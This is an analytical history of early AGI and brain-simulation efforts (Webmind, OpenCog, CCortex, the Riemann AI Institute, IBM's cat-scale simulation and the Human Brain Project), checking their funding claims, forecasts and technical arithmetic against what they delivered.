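Few AI researchers would have been interested in checking. In *Webmind*, Goertzel repeats a breakdown of the field by the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss. Voss estimated that 80% of the people working in AI didn't believe in general intelligence as a concept. Of those who did, 80% thought it impossible or very distant, 80% of the remainder worked on narrow projects anyway, and 80% of the rest had the wrong theory, which leaves one researcher in 625. The percentages are obviously guesses, but if general intelligence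 was anywhere near this unpopular, the lack of expert endorsements was only weak evidence against Webmind.

### Did the money run out, or did the design fail?

Webmind ran out of money. An overseas media firm had agreed in the summer of 2000 to invest, but it withdrew after eight months of negotiation, while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer. Part of a replacement round fell through when a scandal affected one of the investors. Technology shares were crashing, and many of Webmind's potential customers had stopped buying software. Goertzel blames bad luck, weak marketing, a slow start in sales and the failure to turn more of the research into products, but not the design.

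The reason the company closed does not show whether the machine would have worked. Version 0.5 of the AI Engine, finished at the start of 2001, was the first to combine all the modules. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously, and its slowness had kept the programmers from testing all of its processes in realistic situations or interesting combinations. Nobody had managed to tune its hundreds of interacting settings. "Baby Webmind" was supposed to learn language by handling files and other objects in a simple simulated world, but it did not yet connect words with its experiences.

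Goertzel estimated that 85–90% of the code was written, and that most of what remained was testing, tuning, teaching and making the system efficient. But testing and teaching would have shown whether the design worked, so the percentage is a poor guide to how close the company was to a thinking machine. He had also thought the team was almost there in 1999, before it had to rewrite the core of the system, and he thought so again in late 2000.

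*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* compares Webmind's staff to the engineers of the world's first rocket, who lose their funding when only the nosecone is missing. The comparison is too kind to Webmind. Rocket engineers can fire an engine on a test stand and calculate whether it will lift the vehicle, but nobody could do an equivalent calculation for a mind, or say with any confidence which parts it needed.

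Two results would have helped show whether Webmind failed for lack of money or because of a bad design, but the company published neither. One was a small version of the system getting better at something as it received more agents, computing time or teaching. The other was the combined engine beating its best single module on some task, since the design relied on intelligence emerging from the combination. Both could have come from toy problems, at a fraction of the cost of the full system. The company had the beginnings of a faster engine, because one of its Brazilian engineers had rewritten the most critical parts of a 750,000-line program in about 5,000 lines. If that version had learned in the simulated world, the funding explanation would be much stronger. More money for the same design would probably have been wasted if the new version had run quickly and learned nothing.

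Goertzel did not blame his rivals' failures on a lack of money. Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in formal logic, had been running since 1984, and he remarked that it had little to show for it. He thought Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large attempt at an integrated AI system, had failed because it lacked a theory of mind. By the same reasoning, his own project could fail because its ideas were wrong, even if it was funded.

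His judgement of another rival, a small Israeli company, now looks mistaken. He thought it concentrated too much on learning language statistically and too little on "deep cognition". Webmind had tried to learn language from text alone, found that this worked poorly and turned to databases of rules compiled by linguists. Large language models have since learned language from text by statistical methods, using vastly more data and computing power than Webmind had. Greater spending on computers was important to their success, though their design differed from Webmind's.

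### Novamente, OpenCog and the next forecast

After Webmind closed, a few dozen people, most of them in Brazil, kept working on the AI Engine without pay. By June 2001 about a dozen former employees had joined Cognitive Bioscience, a new company under Goertzel, to sell software for analysing gene and protein data. Its *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001) gave its mission as "to dominate the market". The company was still looking for its first funding. Goertzel continued his work on general intelligence in a project called Novamente, and by 2003 he was questioning other people's AGI plans as well as promoting his own. In 2008 he and his colleagues launched OpenCog, whose AGI design, OpenCogPrime, was similar to Novamente's. OpenCog's code was open to everyone, which corrected one of Webmind's worst faults, and researchers published work based on it in journals and at conferences.

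That year Goertzel, by then research director of the Singularity Institute, estimated that OpenCogPrime could reach human-level AGI in 3 to 10 years. He called this his best judgement and said he had no proof that the design would work. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that with care and luck $1.5 million a year might bring amazing results in as little as three years.

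The cheaper plan comes to $4.5 million, less than a quarter of what Webmind had raised. If that figure was realistic, lack of money can't have been Webmind's only serious problem. Goertzel could fairly answer that Webmind had spent much of its money on products and salespeople, and the rest on finding out what to build.

The ten years ended in 2018 without a human-level system from OpenCog. Goertzel can say that the forecast didn't fail, because it depended on funding he considered adequate, which neither Novamente nor OpenCog had ever had as of 2008. But the speed problem should have become much easier even without new investors. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, an engine a few hundred times too slow in 2001 would be fast enough by about 2018 at the same cost. This isn't a clean test, since OpenCog had different code and less money than Webmind, but it makes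 it more likely that the designs lacked something besides funding. Goertzel's diagnosis had hardly changed. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020) reported that he regarded money and infrastructure as the only real obstacles.

Shane Legg also worked at Webmind. He later co-founded DeepMind, in 2010, so Webmind's collapse was a poor basis for judging everyone who had worked there. DeepMind's success is not evidence for the psynet model, because DeepMind became known for quite different methods, chiefly neural networks that learn by trial and error. However, the definition of intelligence that Legg published with Marcus Hutter in 2007 is very close to the one Goertzel had used at Webmind.

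## CCortex and the Riemann Institute, 2003–2004: questions about money and staff

Marcos Guillen ran Red Internauta, Spain's largest independent dial-up internet provider, before founding Artificial Development in California. The new company planned to build CCortex, a software copy of the human cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) with 20 billion simulated neurons. In September 2003, Guillen spoke to a general audience that included Goertzel at the Accelerating Change conference at Stanford, a forum on rapid technological progress. The organisers promised 24 "prominent thinkers", according to *The World's First Singularity Conference* (2003).

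Guillen presented 28 slides in 25 minutes, and Chou copied them into his notes. Guillen argued that current theories of the mind involved very large populations of neurons, so nobody could test them on small networks. He said engineers should build a full-sized network and let researchers test their theories on it. The company hoped to learn how the brain stores memories, then reproduce the decision-making of mammals, and eventually human-level thought. The slides gave no dates for these goals.

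Two days later the company announced in a press release, which SpaceDaily published as *Artificial Development To Build Biggest Spiking Neural Network* (2003), that it had assembled the first working part of a prototype and would start testing in October. So in 2003 Guillen claimed to have only part of a computer and a plan, not AGI.

### The arithmetic on the slides

The slides contain enough numbers to check the plan. Each of the 20 billion neurons has 1,000 connections, and the program updates everything 50 times a second:

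20 billion × 1,000 × 50 = 1,000 trillion operations per second

The company put the maximum requirement at 1,000 teraflops, or 1,000 trillion calculations a second, for simple operations on 8-bit numbers. The slides also give a figure of 250 teraflops for 32-bit operations, apparently because a processor can pack four 8-bit numbers into the space of one 32-bit number. The 32-bit figure was roughly the power of 62,500 Pentium 4 chips. The planned cluster had 1,000 processors and a theoretical peak of 4.8 teraflops, about a fiftieth of the 32-bit requirement.

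The press release described a smaller network, with 2 trillion connections instead of 20 trillion. The company doesn't seem to have explained the difference, which greatly affects whether the plan could work.

| | Slides | Press release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Connections per neuron | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total connections | 20 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Speed needed for 50 updates a second (32-bit) | 250 teraflops | 25 teraflops |
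| Updates a second at the cluster's peak speed | about 1 | about 10 |
| Memory at 8 bits per connection | 20 terabytes | 2 terabytes |

The press release promised to update each neuron "several times per second". At its theoretical peak, which real programs hardly ever reach, the cluster could have done that with 2 trillion connections, but with 20 trillion it could have managed only about one update a second.

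Memory was a tighter limit than speed. According to the press release, the cluster had 1.5 terabytes of working memory. Even the smaller network would not quite fit in that without compression, and the larger one needed 20 terabytes, about 13 times as much. The rest could go on the cluster's 80 terabytes of hard disks, but these would have been far too slow. Spread over 500 machines, 80 terabytes is 160 gigabytes each, about the capacity of one disk at the time, and such a disk could read perhaps 50 megabytes a second. At that rate, the whole cluster would have taken about 13 minutes to read 20 terabytes once.

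The 8 bits also had to describe the strength of a connection, its direction and its position on the cell. That left no room to record which neuron was at the other end. Identifying one neuron among 20 billion takes 35 bits, so a complete list of connections for the larger network would fill more than 100 terabytes. A program can avoid storing most of this by working out the wiring from a rule, if someone knows that rule.

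### Would updating only the active neurons have been enough?

Guillen replied to the speed problem that the 250 teraflops was a deliberately cautious maximum. CCortex would need much less, he said, because it would update only neurons that were receiving input or had recently been active. It would also compress its data and look up common results instead of calculating them.

The slides included the same calculation for a Pentium 4, to show how misleading the maximum could be. The chip has 100 million transistors switching four billion times a second, so by this method emulating one Pentium 4 would take about three million Pentium 4s. This is a fair point about crude estimates. But engineers can emulate a Pentium 4 with far less computing power because they know what the transistors are for and can write a program that gives the same results without imitating each one, and nobody had that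 knowledge of the cortex.

To run the larger network at 50 updates a second, the company had to skip about 98% of the work. But the company assumed in one slide that most neurons fire 40 to 60 times a second. At that rate, most neurons would be active at almost every update, and there would be hardly any to skip.

Recordings from animals suggest that real cortical neurons fire much less often on average, perhaps about once a second. A neuroscientist on the staff could have told Guillen this. At that rate, the larger network would need about 5 teraflops, close to the cluster's peak, but it still wouldn't fit in memory.

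The company could have tested the shortcut on a single computer, without finishing the cluster or revealing how the mind works. It needed to run a small network twice, once updating every neuron and once updating only the active ones, and show that both runs produced the same activity. It could then have reported how much work the shortcut saved and whether the saving persisted as the network grew.

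Other critics thought the 250 teraflops was far too low. KurzweilAI's *Supercomputer-based neural net to mimic the brain planned* (2003) quoted Ramez Naam, a technology executive and author, who said neurons do much more than add up their inputs: they have their own memory, respond to precise timing and change which genes they use. Naam put the lowest credible estimate for simulating a brain at 10²¹ or 10²² operations a second, at least a million times the company's figure. An audience member had raised the same 10²¹ figure with Guillen, who replied, "We're just starting. We're not there yet."

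Naam's objection is strong against the "highly realistic simulation" promised in the press release. It is weaker against the hope of building an intelligent machine, which might not need to imitate gene activity. How much biological detail intelligence requires was still an open question, and Guillen could reasonably say that CCortex would help to answer it.

In 2005 an anonymous blogger who had built similar networks compared the company's figures with their own experience. *Artificial Development* (2005) reports that one computer with a gigabyte of memory could comfortably hold 200,000 neurons with 100 connections each, and that even in quiet periods the program ran 200 times slower than real time. CCortex would have put 40 million neurons on each machine. At 1,000 connections per neuron, that is 2,000 times as many connections as the blogger's computer could comfortably hold. The blogger's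 neurons were more elaborate and CCortex's machines had about three times the memory, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

In the same post, the blogger wrongly dismissed Numenta, another company with a brain-inspired design, as a fake. Numenta later released working code.

Guillen planned to simulate 45 times as many connections as IBM managed five years later, with about a thirtieth as many processors. By October 2008 IBM could simulate 55 million neurons and 440 billion connections in nearly real time on 32,768 processors, as its researcher Dharmendra Modha wrote in the blog post *Financial Times* (2008).

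### Money, staff and the missing wiring

KurzweilAI noted that the Guardian had included Guillen, formerly of Red Internauta, in a list of the young rich, with a fortune of £29.6 million. Someone that rich could afford a thousand ordinary processors, which is a reasonable answer to the question about money. The plan may have been unsound, but there is no reason to think Guillen invented the cluster to get money from investors.

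He had a much weaker answer about staff. He expected programmers to combine existing brain research, but his slides list a "lack of detail in our knowledge of neural structures and circuitry" among the obstacles. CCortex was supposed to run on a database of the brain's circuits, and in 2003 no laboratory had a wiring diagram of the human cortex. Collecting published papers would not have filled that gap, though a neuroscientist could have identified which parts of the database would be guesswork.

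In the same article, Goertzel criticized the company's lack of neuroscience expertise rather than its computing power. He thought it had "no particular insight into the operation of the human brain" and expected its first efforts to lead nowhere interesting, though he allowed that it might produce something useful if it later worked with people who understood neuroscience. His assessment seems about right. He had a competing project, Novamente, which is a reason for some caution, but his main factual point was that the staff were all programmers, and Guillen had said so himself.

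Even with a perfect wiring diagram, the project would still have needed a way to tell whether the machine was working. Webmind at least had a list of abilities for its first version, such as conversing in simple English. The CCortex slides describe products that might follow from success, including better search engines and voice controls for phones, but they don't specify any task that the first cluster had to perform. When Goertzel asked about language, the one ability that everybody in the room could have tested, Guillen said it was far in the future.

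Guillen thought the final product would probably run on special hardware, and pointed to graphics chips that already did 300 billion calculations a second for $300. Graphics chips later became the standard hardware for training neural networks, although those networks aren't copies of the cortex.

### What became of CCortex

In the summer of 2004 the company announced Kjell, a computer "persona" that ran on CCortex. Trainers typed simple commands and rewarded good text replies. The company conceded that Kjell had no visual or auditory cortex, and that other structures, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory, could not yet do most of their normal jobs. It nevertheless advertised Kjell as "a realistic representation of the workflow of the human cortex" on a web page that a forum user copied into *The CCortex Project*.

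Even a small program can learn which replies to typed commands earn a reward, so Kjell's conversations would have been poor evidence for a working cortex of 20 billion neurons even if outsiders had been able to try them. The company doesn't seem to have offered them the chance. It put slides, press releases and product descriptions on the web, but apparently never published a paper, code or a test result that other researchers could check.

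The press release said that the finished cluster would be among the 20 fastest computers in the world. The company could have proved its hardware claims quite easily through the TOP500, an existing public ranking of supercomputers by their measured speed on a standard problem. A high place would have confirmed that the machine existed and worked, though it would not have been evidence about the brain.

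The company's figures spread much more widely than the objections to them. SpaceDaily printed the press release without outside comment. A month later, the blog post *Robotic AI using Neural Nets* (2003) started from the planned cluster, assumed that computers would become a thousand times more powerful every twenty years, and predicted inexpensive supercomputers with the power of a human brain by 2023. KurzweilAI did better by asking two people for their opinions.

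By July 2004 CCortex was being described as if the full network already existed. The World 2 Come's *An artificial cortex has 20 billion neurons* (2004) quoted a present-tense description of CCortex "with 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion connections", which made it up to 10,000 times larger than any earlier attempt. The number of connections had returned to the higher figure, but the working memory had shrunk from 1.5 terabytes to 1. The company's page in *The CCortex Project*, apparently a later version, says that CCortex *will* have up to 20 billion neurons "upon completion". The text of the 2004 description was still circulating in October 2008.

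Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, later found the company's newer descriptions of the project more biologically realistic than those of 2003. He still called them "neurovoodoo" and asked what kind of work the system was going to do and why. Nothing the company had released answered that question. Yudkowsky also wrote that the company had received millions of dollars in funding, which may have been Guillen's own money.

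Artificial Development's web address, ad.com, passed to Guillen personally in January 2008, according to The Next Web's *Domain name Ad.com acquired for $1.4 Million* (2009). An advertising entrepreneur won it at auction for that price in April 2009. TheDomains (2009) reported that the internet company AOL then claimed rights to the name, the buyer refused to complete the purchase, and Guillen sued. The auction suggests that by 2009 Guillen thought the name was worth more to an advertiser than to the CCortex project, but it doesn't prove that work on CCortex had stopped, since a company can move to another address.

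### An institute with a staff of one

In April 2004, seven months after Guillen's talk, Marc Geddes announced the Riemann Artificial Intelligence Institute on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology. Geddes, a freelance writer, planned to build software that could reason about mathematics, use it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and then develop AGI.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and the Clay Mathematics Institute was offering $1 million for a proof. Geddes expected to have one in 2 to 5 years. He wanted five full-time staff on $20,000 a year each and another $100,000 a year for living space and equipment, a total of $200,000 a year. Five years would cost $1 million, which the prize would repay. The prize would not cover any delay beyond that, and the budget did not allow for the Clay Institute's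 rule that a proof must survive at least two years of scrutiny after publication before the prize is paid.

He estimated that AGI itself would take "anywhere from 2-50 years", a range so wide that hardly any outcome could prove him wrong. He also defined AGI inconsistently, requiring a capacity for learning greater than a human's in one paragraph and only a comparable one in another.

Nobody needed to ask Geddes about money or staff. His post explained that the institute had no legal status, no funding, no premises and no website. Geddes was the only person working for it, part-time and without pay, and he was approaching businessmen and philanthropists in New Zealand and Australia. (He also offered to donate funds to other AGI projects "where possible".)

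Goertzel answered the same day in *RE: I'm making my move!* (2004). He advised Geddes to show some success on a simpler theorem-proving task before asking for money to attack the Riemann hypothesis. If Geddes couldn't do that, he should recruit someone with a record in automated theorem proving, though Goertzel warned that the specialists he knew were conservative and probably wouldn't join. Theorem provers of the time worked well only when people kept telling them which line of proof to follow, so Goertzel thought a really good new design could beat them without too much trouble.

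This would have been good advice for Guillen too. Outsiders can immediately check a result on a smaller problem. Recruiting an expert is weaker evidence, but it means at least one qualified person has looked at the plan and thinks it is worth their time.

Goertzel also suggested that an AI system could learn how mathematicians reason by studying the proofs in Mizar, a large library of mathematics written in a strict formal language. He thought that loading Mizar into a "reasonably robust" AGI design would probably make unprecedented progress fairly simple. That sounds optimistic, since he had been working on such designs for years and did not report having done it.

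In a message with the same title, Geddes (2004) thanked him for the ideas and explained that he had picked the Riemann hypothesis because it was famous enough to make people "sit up and take notice". He wrote that the solution was "not the important thing", since trying to find it should produce useful results. This weakened the plan considerably, because the prize money was supposed to pay for it and a proof was the one outcome everybody would have accepted as a success. He hoped that by the end of the year there would at least be an institute "with a team of one working away part-time".

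Geddes was much more candid about his institute's weaknesses than Artificial Development was about its own. A reader could see within a minute that the institute was not a working laboratory and was very unlikely to succeed, which made his post harmless in a way that the CCortex publicity wasn't. But his candour about money didn't make his plan any better, and he said almost nothing about how his software would work, so outsiders had no design to criticise. Guillen's slides for Artificial Development gave enough technical detail for outsiders to find the errors.

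### Conferences and a journal for AGI

Guillen and Geddes both got their criticism from whoever was in the room or on the mailing list. AGI researchers had few better places to get it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, explains in *Artificial General Intelligence* that mainstream AI researchers did not widely accept the AGI approach, so AGI researchers set up their own conferences and journal.

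The AGI conferences began with a small workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. The first full conference, AGI-08, met at the University of Memphis on 1–3 March 2008, in cooperation with the main American association for AI research. Goertzel, one of its organisers, wrote in the conference announcement that he hoped it would help to make AGI "a coherent and critical field of research". Anyone could attend. The organisers accepted 49 papers, and Wang, Goertzel and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis edited a published volume of the speakers' papers.

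The Journal of Artificial General Intelligence opened for submissions on 30 September 2008. It charged authors nothing and let them choose between traditional and open peer review (Suber 2008). Its first issue came out in December 2009, and dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 1* lists an editorial and three papers. Wang, the journal's editor, wrote the editorial and one of the papers. Bill Hibbard wrote another, about bias in formal measures of intelligence. Claims based on such measures should face this kind of criticism.

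The journal remained small, but it published established researchers as well as outsiders. Contributors to its February 2020 issue included Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on learning by trial and error.

Reviewers at these venues wouldn't reject a paper just because it aimed at general intelligence, so a rejection was more likely to be about the work. Acceptance is harder to interpret because the field was small, many reviewers presumably knew the authors, and some conference organizers, including Goertzel, were promoting AGI designs themselves. The reviewers also had no agreed standard to apply. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book, Wang and Goertzel still saw a need to clarify the field's foundations.

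The conferences rewarded ideas as well as results. The sixth, held in Beijing in 2013, gave prizes for the best paper, the best student paper and the best AGI-related idea (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013, *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*). None was specifically for a working system or for repeating somebody else's result. This is understandable for a young field, but the prizes did little to encourage the kind of evidence that Webmind and CCortex had lacked.

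There is little sign that the conferences or the journal changed how people judged public announcements of AGI. If Guillen had submitted a paper, a reviewer could have made him explain before his talk whether CCortex had 2 trillion connections or 20 trillion. But a company that wanted publicity could still issue a press release instead.

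## IBM's cat-scale simulation and the Human Brain Project, 2009–2023

In November 2009 IBM announced that it had simulated a network of brain cells larger than the cortex of a cat. Unlike the company behind CCortex, IBM had completed a computer run, reported measured results in a conference paper and won a major prize. Five days after the announcement, the neuroscientist Henry Markram called it a scam. In July 2009 Markram had told an audience that a human brain could be built within ten years, and the European Union later chose his project for up to €1 billion in funding. IBM and Markram both had strong credentials, public money and the approval of expert reviewers, but the reviewers had approved much less than the public heard about.

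### What IBM ran

IBM's work was part of SyNAPSE, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid competing teams to design brain-inspired electronics. The computer scientist Dharmendra Modha managed the IBM team, which wanted to use the simulation to guide the design of a chip.

*The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator called C2, which ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. One of the simulated networks had 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. It filled nearly all of the memory, using about 16 bytes per synapse, compared with the one byte that CCortex had allowed.

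Each neuron in C2 was a single point that added up its incoming signals and fired when the total was high enough. C2 left out the long branches of real neurons and most of their ion channels, the tiny pores in the cell membrane that their electrical signals depend on. Its synapses were more elaborate, since they could change strength as the network ran. The wiring followed statistics from a study of cat cortex, because nobody had a complete map of a cat's neural connections.

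C2 took 643 seconds to simulate one second of activity if the neurons fired once a second on average, and proportionally longer if they fired more often. IBM (2009) nevertheless announced a "near real-time cortical simulation of the brain". Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where one of the paper's authors worked, repeated the phrase in a news release, Vu's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (2009).

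On the day of the announcement, Modha wrote on his blog that the cat-scale simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time (*Archives for 2009*, 2009). He had described IBM's earlier rat-scale simulation as nearly real-time, but in his 2009 list he gave its speed as ten times slower than real time.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% of mouse scale, 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 |
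| Rat scale, 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 10 |
| 1% of human scale, March 2009 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 100–1,000 |
| Cat scale, November 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 100–1,000 |
| Follow-up, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 |

The last row comes from *10^14*, an IBM report by Wong, Preissl and colleagues on a different simulator. The network it simulated had about six times as many neurons as a human brain but couldn't hold a conversation or do anything else that people do, so neuron count is evidently a poor measure of how close a simulation is to a mind.

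### What the reviewers approved and what the press reported

IBM's team won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards outstanding performance on supercomputers, in the special category for techniques that reached new levels of performance on a real application. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) quoted the prize's terms to readers who wanted the judges to revoke it. It also quoted Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, who was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% across the processors. Chandler doubted that other neural simulators could handle a machine of this size. Chandler's group worked with IBM's competitors in SyNAPSE, which makes the praise more credible.

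IBM later gave the paper an award. The citation, which Modha (2010) reproduced in *IBM's Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award*, is mostly about how the run time changed as the team added processors, both when the problem stayed the same size and when it grew. It also credits the team with the first simulation of a cortex at the scale of a cat's, but it mentions no test of whether the simulated cortex worked like a cat's. Experts in supercomputing could judge the simulation's size and speed without judging its biological accuracy.

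TechRadar's *IBM's latest supercomputer is cleverer than a cat* (2009) made that claim in its title, apparently half in jest. Discover's *IBM's billion neuron simulation can match a cat's brainpower* said that the simulation had more brainpower than a cat. Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, reported that IBM had managed to "completely simulate" the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. The 4.5% figure was also confusing, but it seems to refer to synapses, since 1.6 billion neurons would be 8% of the 20 billion that Fischetti gives for a human.

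Modha had tried to prevent this. He wrote on his blog that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that a film of activity spreading through the network in the shape of IBM's logo did not show the network learning the logo. According to Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), he had also said before the announcement that the simulation was not functionally as powerful as a cat's brain. IBM was less careful in its press release, which opened with progress toward a computer that "simulates and emulates the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition". A hurried reader could easily think IBM had already built such a computer.

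### Markram's letter

Markram led Blue Brain, a project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) that simulated small pieces of rat cortex in much greater detail. He sent his letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and to many reporters. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) dates the letter to 23 November.

In the copy jbenet (2012) posted online, Markram's main technical objection is that IBM used "point neurons", with no branches, no detailed ion channels and "totally trivial synapses". He claimed other simulators could do the same "this very second" on a big enough computer. He called the result "light years away from a cat brain" and less complex than an ant's. He was shocked that IBM and DARPA had supported the announcement and that the judges had given it a prize.

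Markram was an expert on the subject, known for experiments showing that a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on when the neurons on either side of it fire. IBM's model used a learning rule based on this effect. But he was also a competitor. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, recounts that Blue Brain began in 2005 as a joint project with IBM, and that relations soured when Modha started his own project. The rivalry may explain the letter's tone, but it doesn't weaken the technical objection, which anybody could check against the paper.

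According to IEEE Spectrum, Modha had already corrected every journalist who interviewed him, telling them that the project was a cat-*scale* simulation and not a cat brain. IBM stood by its announcement, according to the blog post *MITS RENEWED FOCUS ON A.I., AND IBMS KITTY BRAINS*.

### Facts, and the word "brain"

Modha and Markram agreed about what was in the model. Weird Things' *ok, so maybe it's not exactly the cat's meow…* (2009) noted that the paper disclosed that the model lacked much of the cortex's detail and used estimated connections. Calling the paper a "scam" was therefore unfair, though Markram was right that the public had been badly misled. "Cat-scale" accurately describes the number of neurons and synapses but misleads people who expect the model to work like a cat's brain. No experiment could settle whether the model was more complex than an ant's brain, because the two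 men had not agreed on how to measure complexity.

Modha and Markram also needed different amounts of detail. Modha wanted to design a chip with simple electronic neurons, so it made sense to simulate simple neurons. In 2014 IBM produced that chip, TrueNorth, with a million neurons. Markram wanted to study diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the biology missing from simple neurons could matter a great deal.

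Some of the dispute was factual. Markram said that simulating a billion points was easy, but the largest such test he mentioned had used tens of millions. Chandler thought other simulators would fail at IBM's scale. Someone could have settled this by running one of them on the same computer, but apparently nobody did. The press release's claim of "near real-time" speed was plainly wrong, and Markram did not mention it in his letter.

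The most important factual question, which CCortex had left open, was whether a simulation needs neurons with branches and detailed ion channels to behave like a brain. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues came close with a model of a fruit fly's whole central brain, published in *Nature*. The model used more than 100,000 simple point neurons, wired according to a map of a real fly's brain, and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in responding to sugar and starting to feed. At least in a fly, a model with the right wiring can apparently predict a good deal of brain activity without branches or detailed ion channels.

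Neither IBM's simulation nor Markram's Blue Brain had the right wiring. Seung explains that Blue Brain connected its neurons partly by chance, wherever their branches happened to touch, and that researchers had already found exceptions to this rule. He also thought Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success, so Markram could not show progress toward a brain. John Horgan made a similar complaint in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*. Neither simulation could sense or move, and the activity in both resembled that of a brain asleep or having a seizure.

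### A human brain by 2019

Markram had said of building a human brain, "We can do it in 10 years." Modha also gave a date of 2019, but for the much more modest goal of a computer powerful enough to run a human-scale network of simple neurons in nearly real time. He estimated that this would take 4 petabytes of memory and an exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second. The first computer to reach an exaflop in the TOP500 ranking did so in 2022, about three years later than he forecast.

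Markram hoped for a conscious machine and told IEEE Spectrum that it would "search the Internet by itself". This amounted to a forecast of artificial general intelligence, though he did not call it that. His evidence was a simulation of about 10,000 rat neurons.

In December 2009 the European Union offered about €1 billion to each of two "Flagship" projects that were risky but might transform their fields. Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that Markram had sat on the 27-member advisory group that endorsed the scheme. Markram then submitted the Human Brain Project, a plan to combine everything known about the brain, from ion channels to conscious decisions, in one simulation. In 2011 it became one of six finalists.

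At a Swiss Academy of Sciences meeting on brain modelling in Bern on 20 January 2012, colleagues questioned Markram about his plan, which one of them called "crap". Rodney Douglas, in whose laboratory Markram had started out, argued that researchers knew so little about the brain that they needed many competing ideas, and feared that one enormous project would use up the money for the rest. Others complained that Markram made his case through the news media instead of scientific papers. Markram replied that neuroscience had no other plan for putting its findings together, and that his project would be open to other people's models.

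By then Blue Brain had simulated 100 linked columns of cortex, or about a million neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Markram expected computing power to double every 18 months, and at that rate it would take about 25 years before a computer of the same cost could simulate that many. But Blue Brain's simulations had grown a hundredfold since 2008 by using better machines, and at that pace they would have reached 86 billion neurons in another ten years. Simulating that many neurons was therefore not an absurd target for a project with a billion euros.

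Collecting the data was a much bigger obstacle. Kevan Martin, who ran a neuroscience institute in Zurich with Douglas, could not imagine anyone getting such detailed measurements from more than a few regions of the rodent brain within a decade. He added that Blue Brain's piece of cortex did almost nothing interesting without sensory input. Both Zurich scientists had reason to worry about their own funding, but Martin's objection was specific and has held up well.

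Blue Brain had recently passed a review. The board that oversees EPFL appointed a four-member panel that included two outspoken critics of Markram's approach, and after the panel reported, the board asked the Swiss parliament for 75 million francs over four years. The critics' presence makes the verdict hard to dismiss as favouritism, but a reviewer could reasonably support Blue Brain for its database and software without believing that it would produce a human brain by 2019.

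### The award and the open letter

On 28 January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its two Flagships. The project was to receive up to €1 billion over ten years, about half from the Commission and the rest from national governments and other partners.

The reviewers of IBM's paper could examine results, but grant reviewers can judge only the competing plans and the applicants' records. A competition for transformative projects also puts cautious applicants at a disadvantage. The award was good evidence that Markram had assembled a capable team and written an impressive proposal, but much weaker evidence that his forecast was right.

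The dispute became public again on 7 July 2014, when 154 researchers sent an open letter to the Commission. About 750 people had signed by September. The organisers included Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva. They were reacting to a plan for the project's next phase that dropped 18 laboratories and a subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour.

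The signatories argued that the project was too narrow and badly managed. They wanted independent scientists with a range of views to review its science and management, and the Commission to publish the review process and the reviewers' names. Failing that, they asked the Commission to spend the money on neuroscience more broadly. They also threatened to boycott the partner projects that were supposed to bring in about half of the budget.

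The project's leaders answered that it was mainly meant to build computing tools, and that cognitive neuroscience could continue in the partner projects. That was a large retreat from the idea of a conscious machine by 2019. The signatories also had interests, since many stood to gain if the money went to neuroscience in general, but their request for an open review was still reasonable.

### Mediation and the end of the project

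The Human Brain Project agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, which was one of the project's main partners. His committee's report, published in March 2015, still sided with the critics on most points. Because Marquardt had ties to the project, the report is more convincing than a favourable one would have been.

The mediators found that Markram chaired all of the project's decision-making bodies and sat on the advisory boards he reported to. They wrote that the project and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations, which had damaged the project's scientific credibility. They recommended new management, the return of cognitive neuroscience and a focus on tools that other researchers could use. The project's board voted to replace the three-man executive committee that Markram led.

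These problems would have been difficult to find by reading a paper or a proposal, because they concerned how people spent money and made decisions after the award. The mediators could examine a running project, but their review came only after hundreds of scientists had complained publicly, and more than a year after funding began.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023. It had cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million, so it never received the full €1 billion. Its roughly 500 researchers produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain and a shared online collection of data and software called EBRAINS. They also developed computers that imitate networks of neurons, and personalised brain models that a French clinical trial began testing as a guide for epilepsy surgery.

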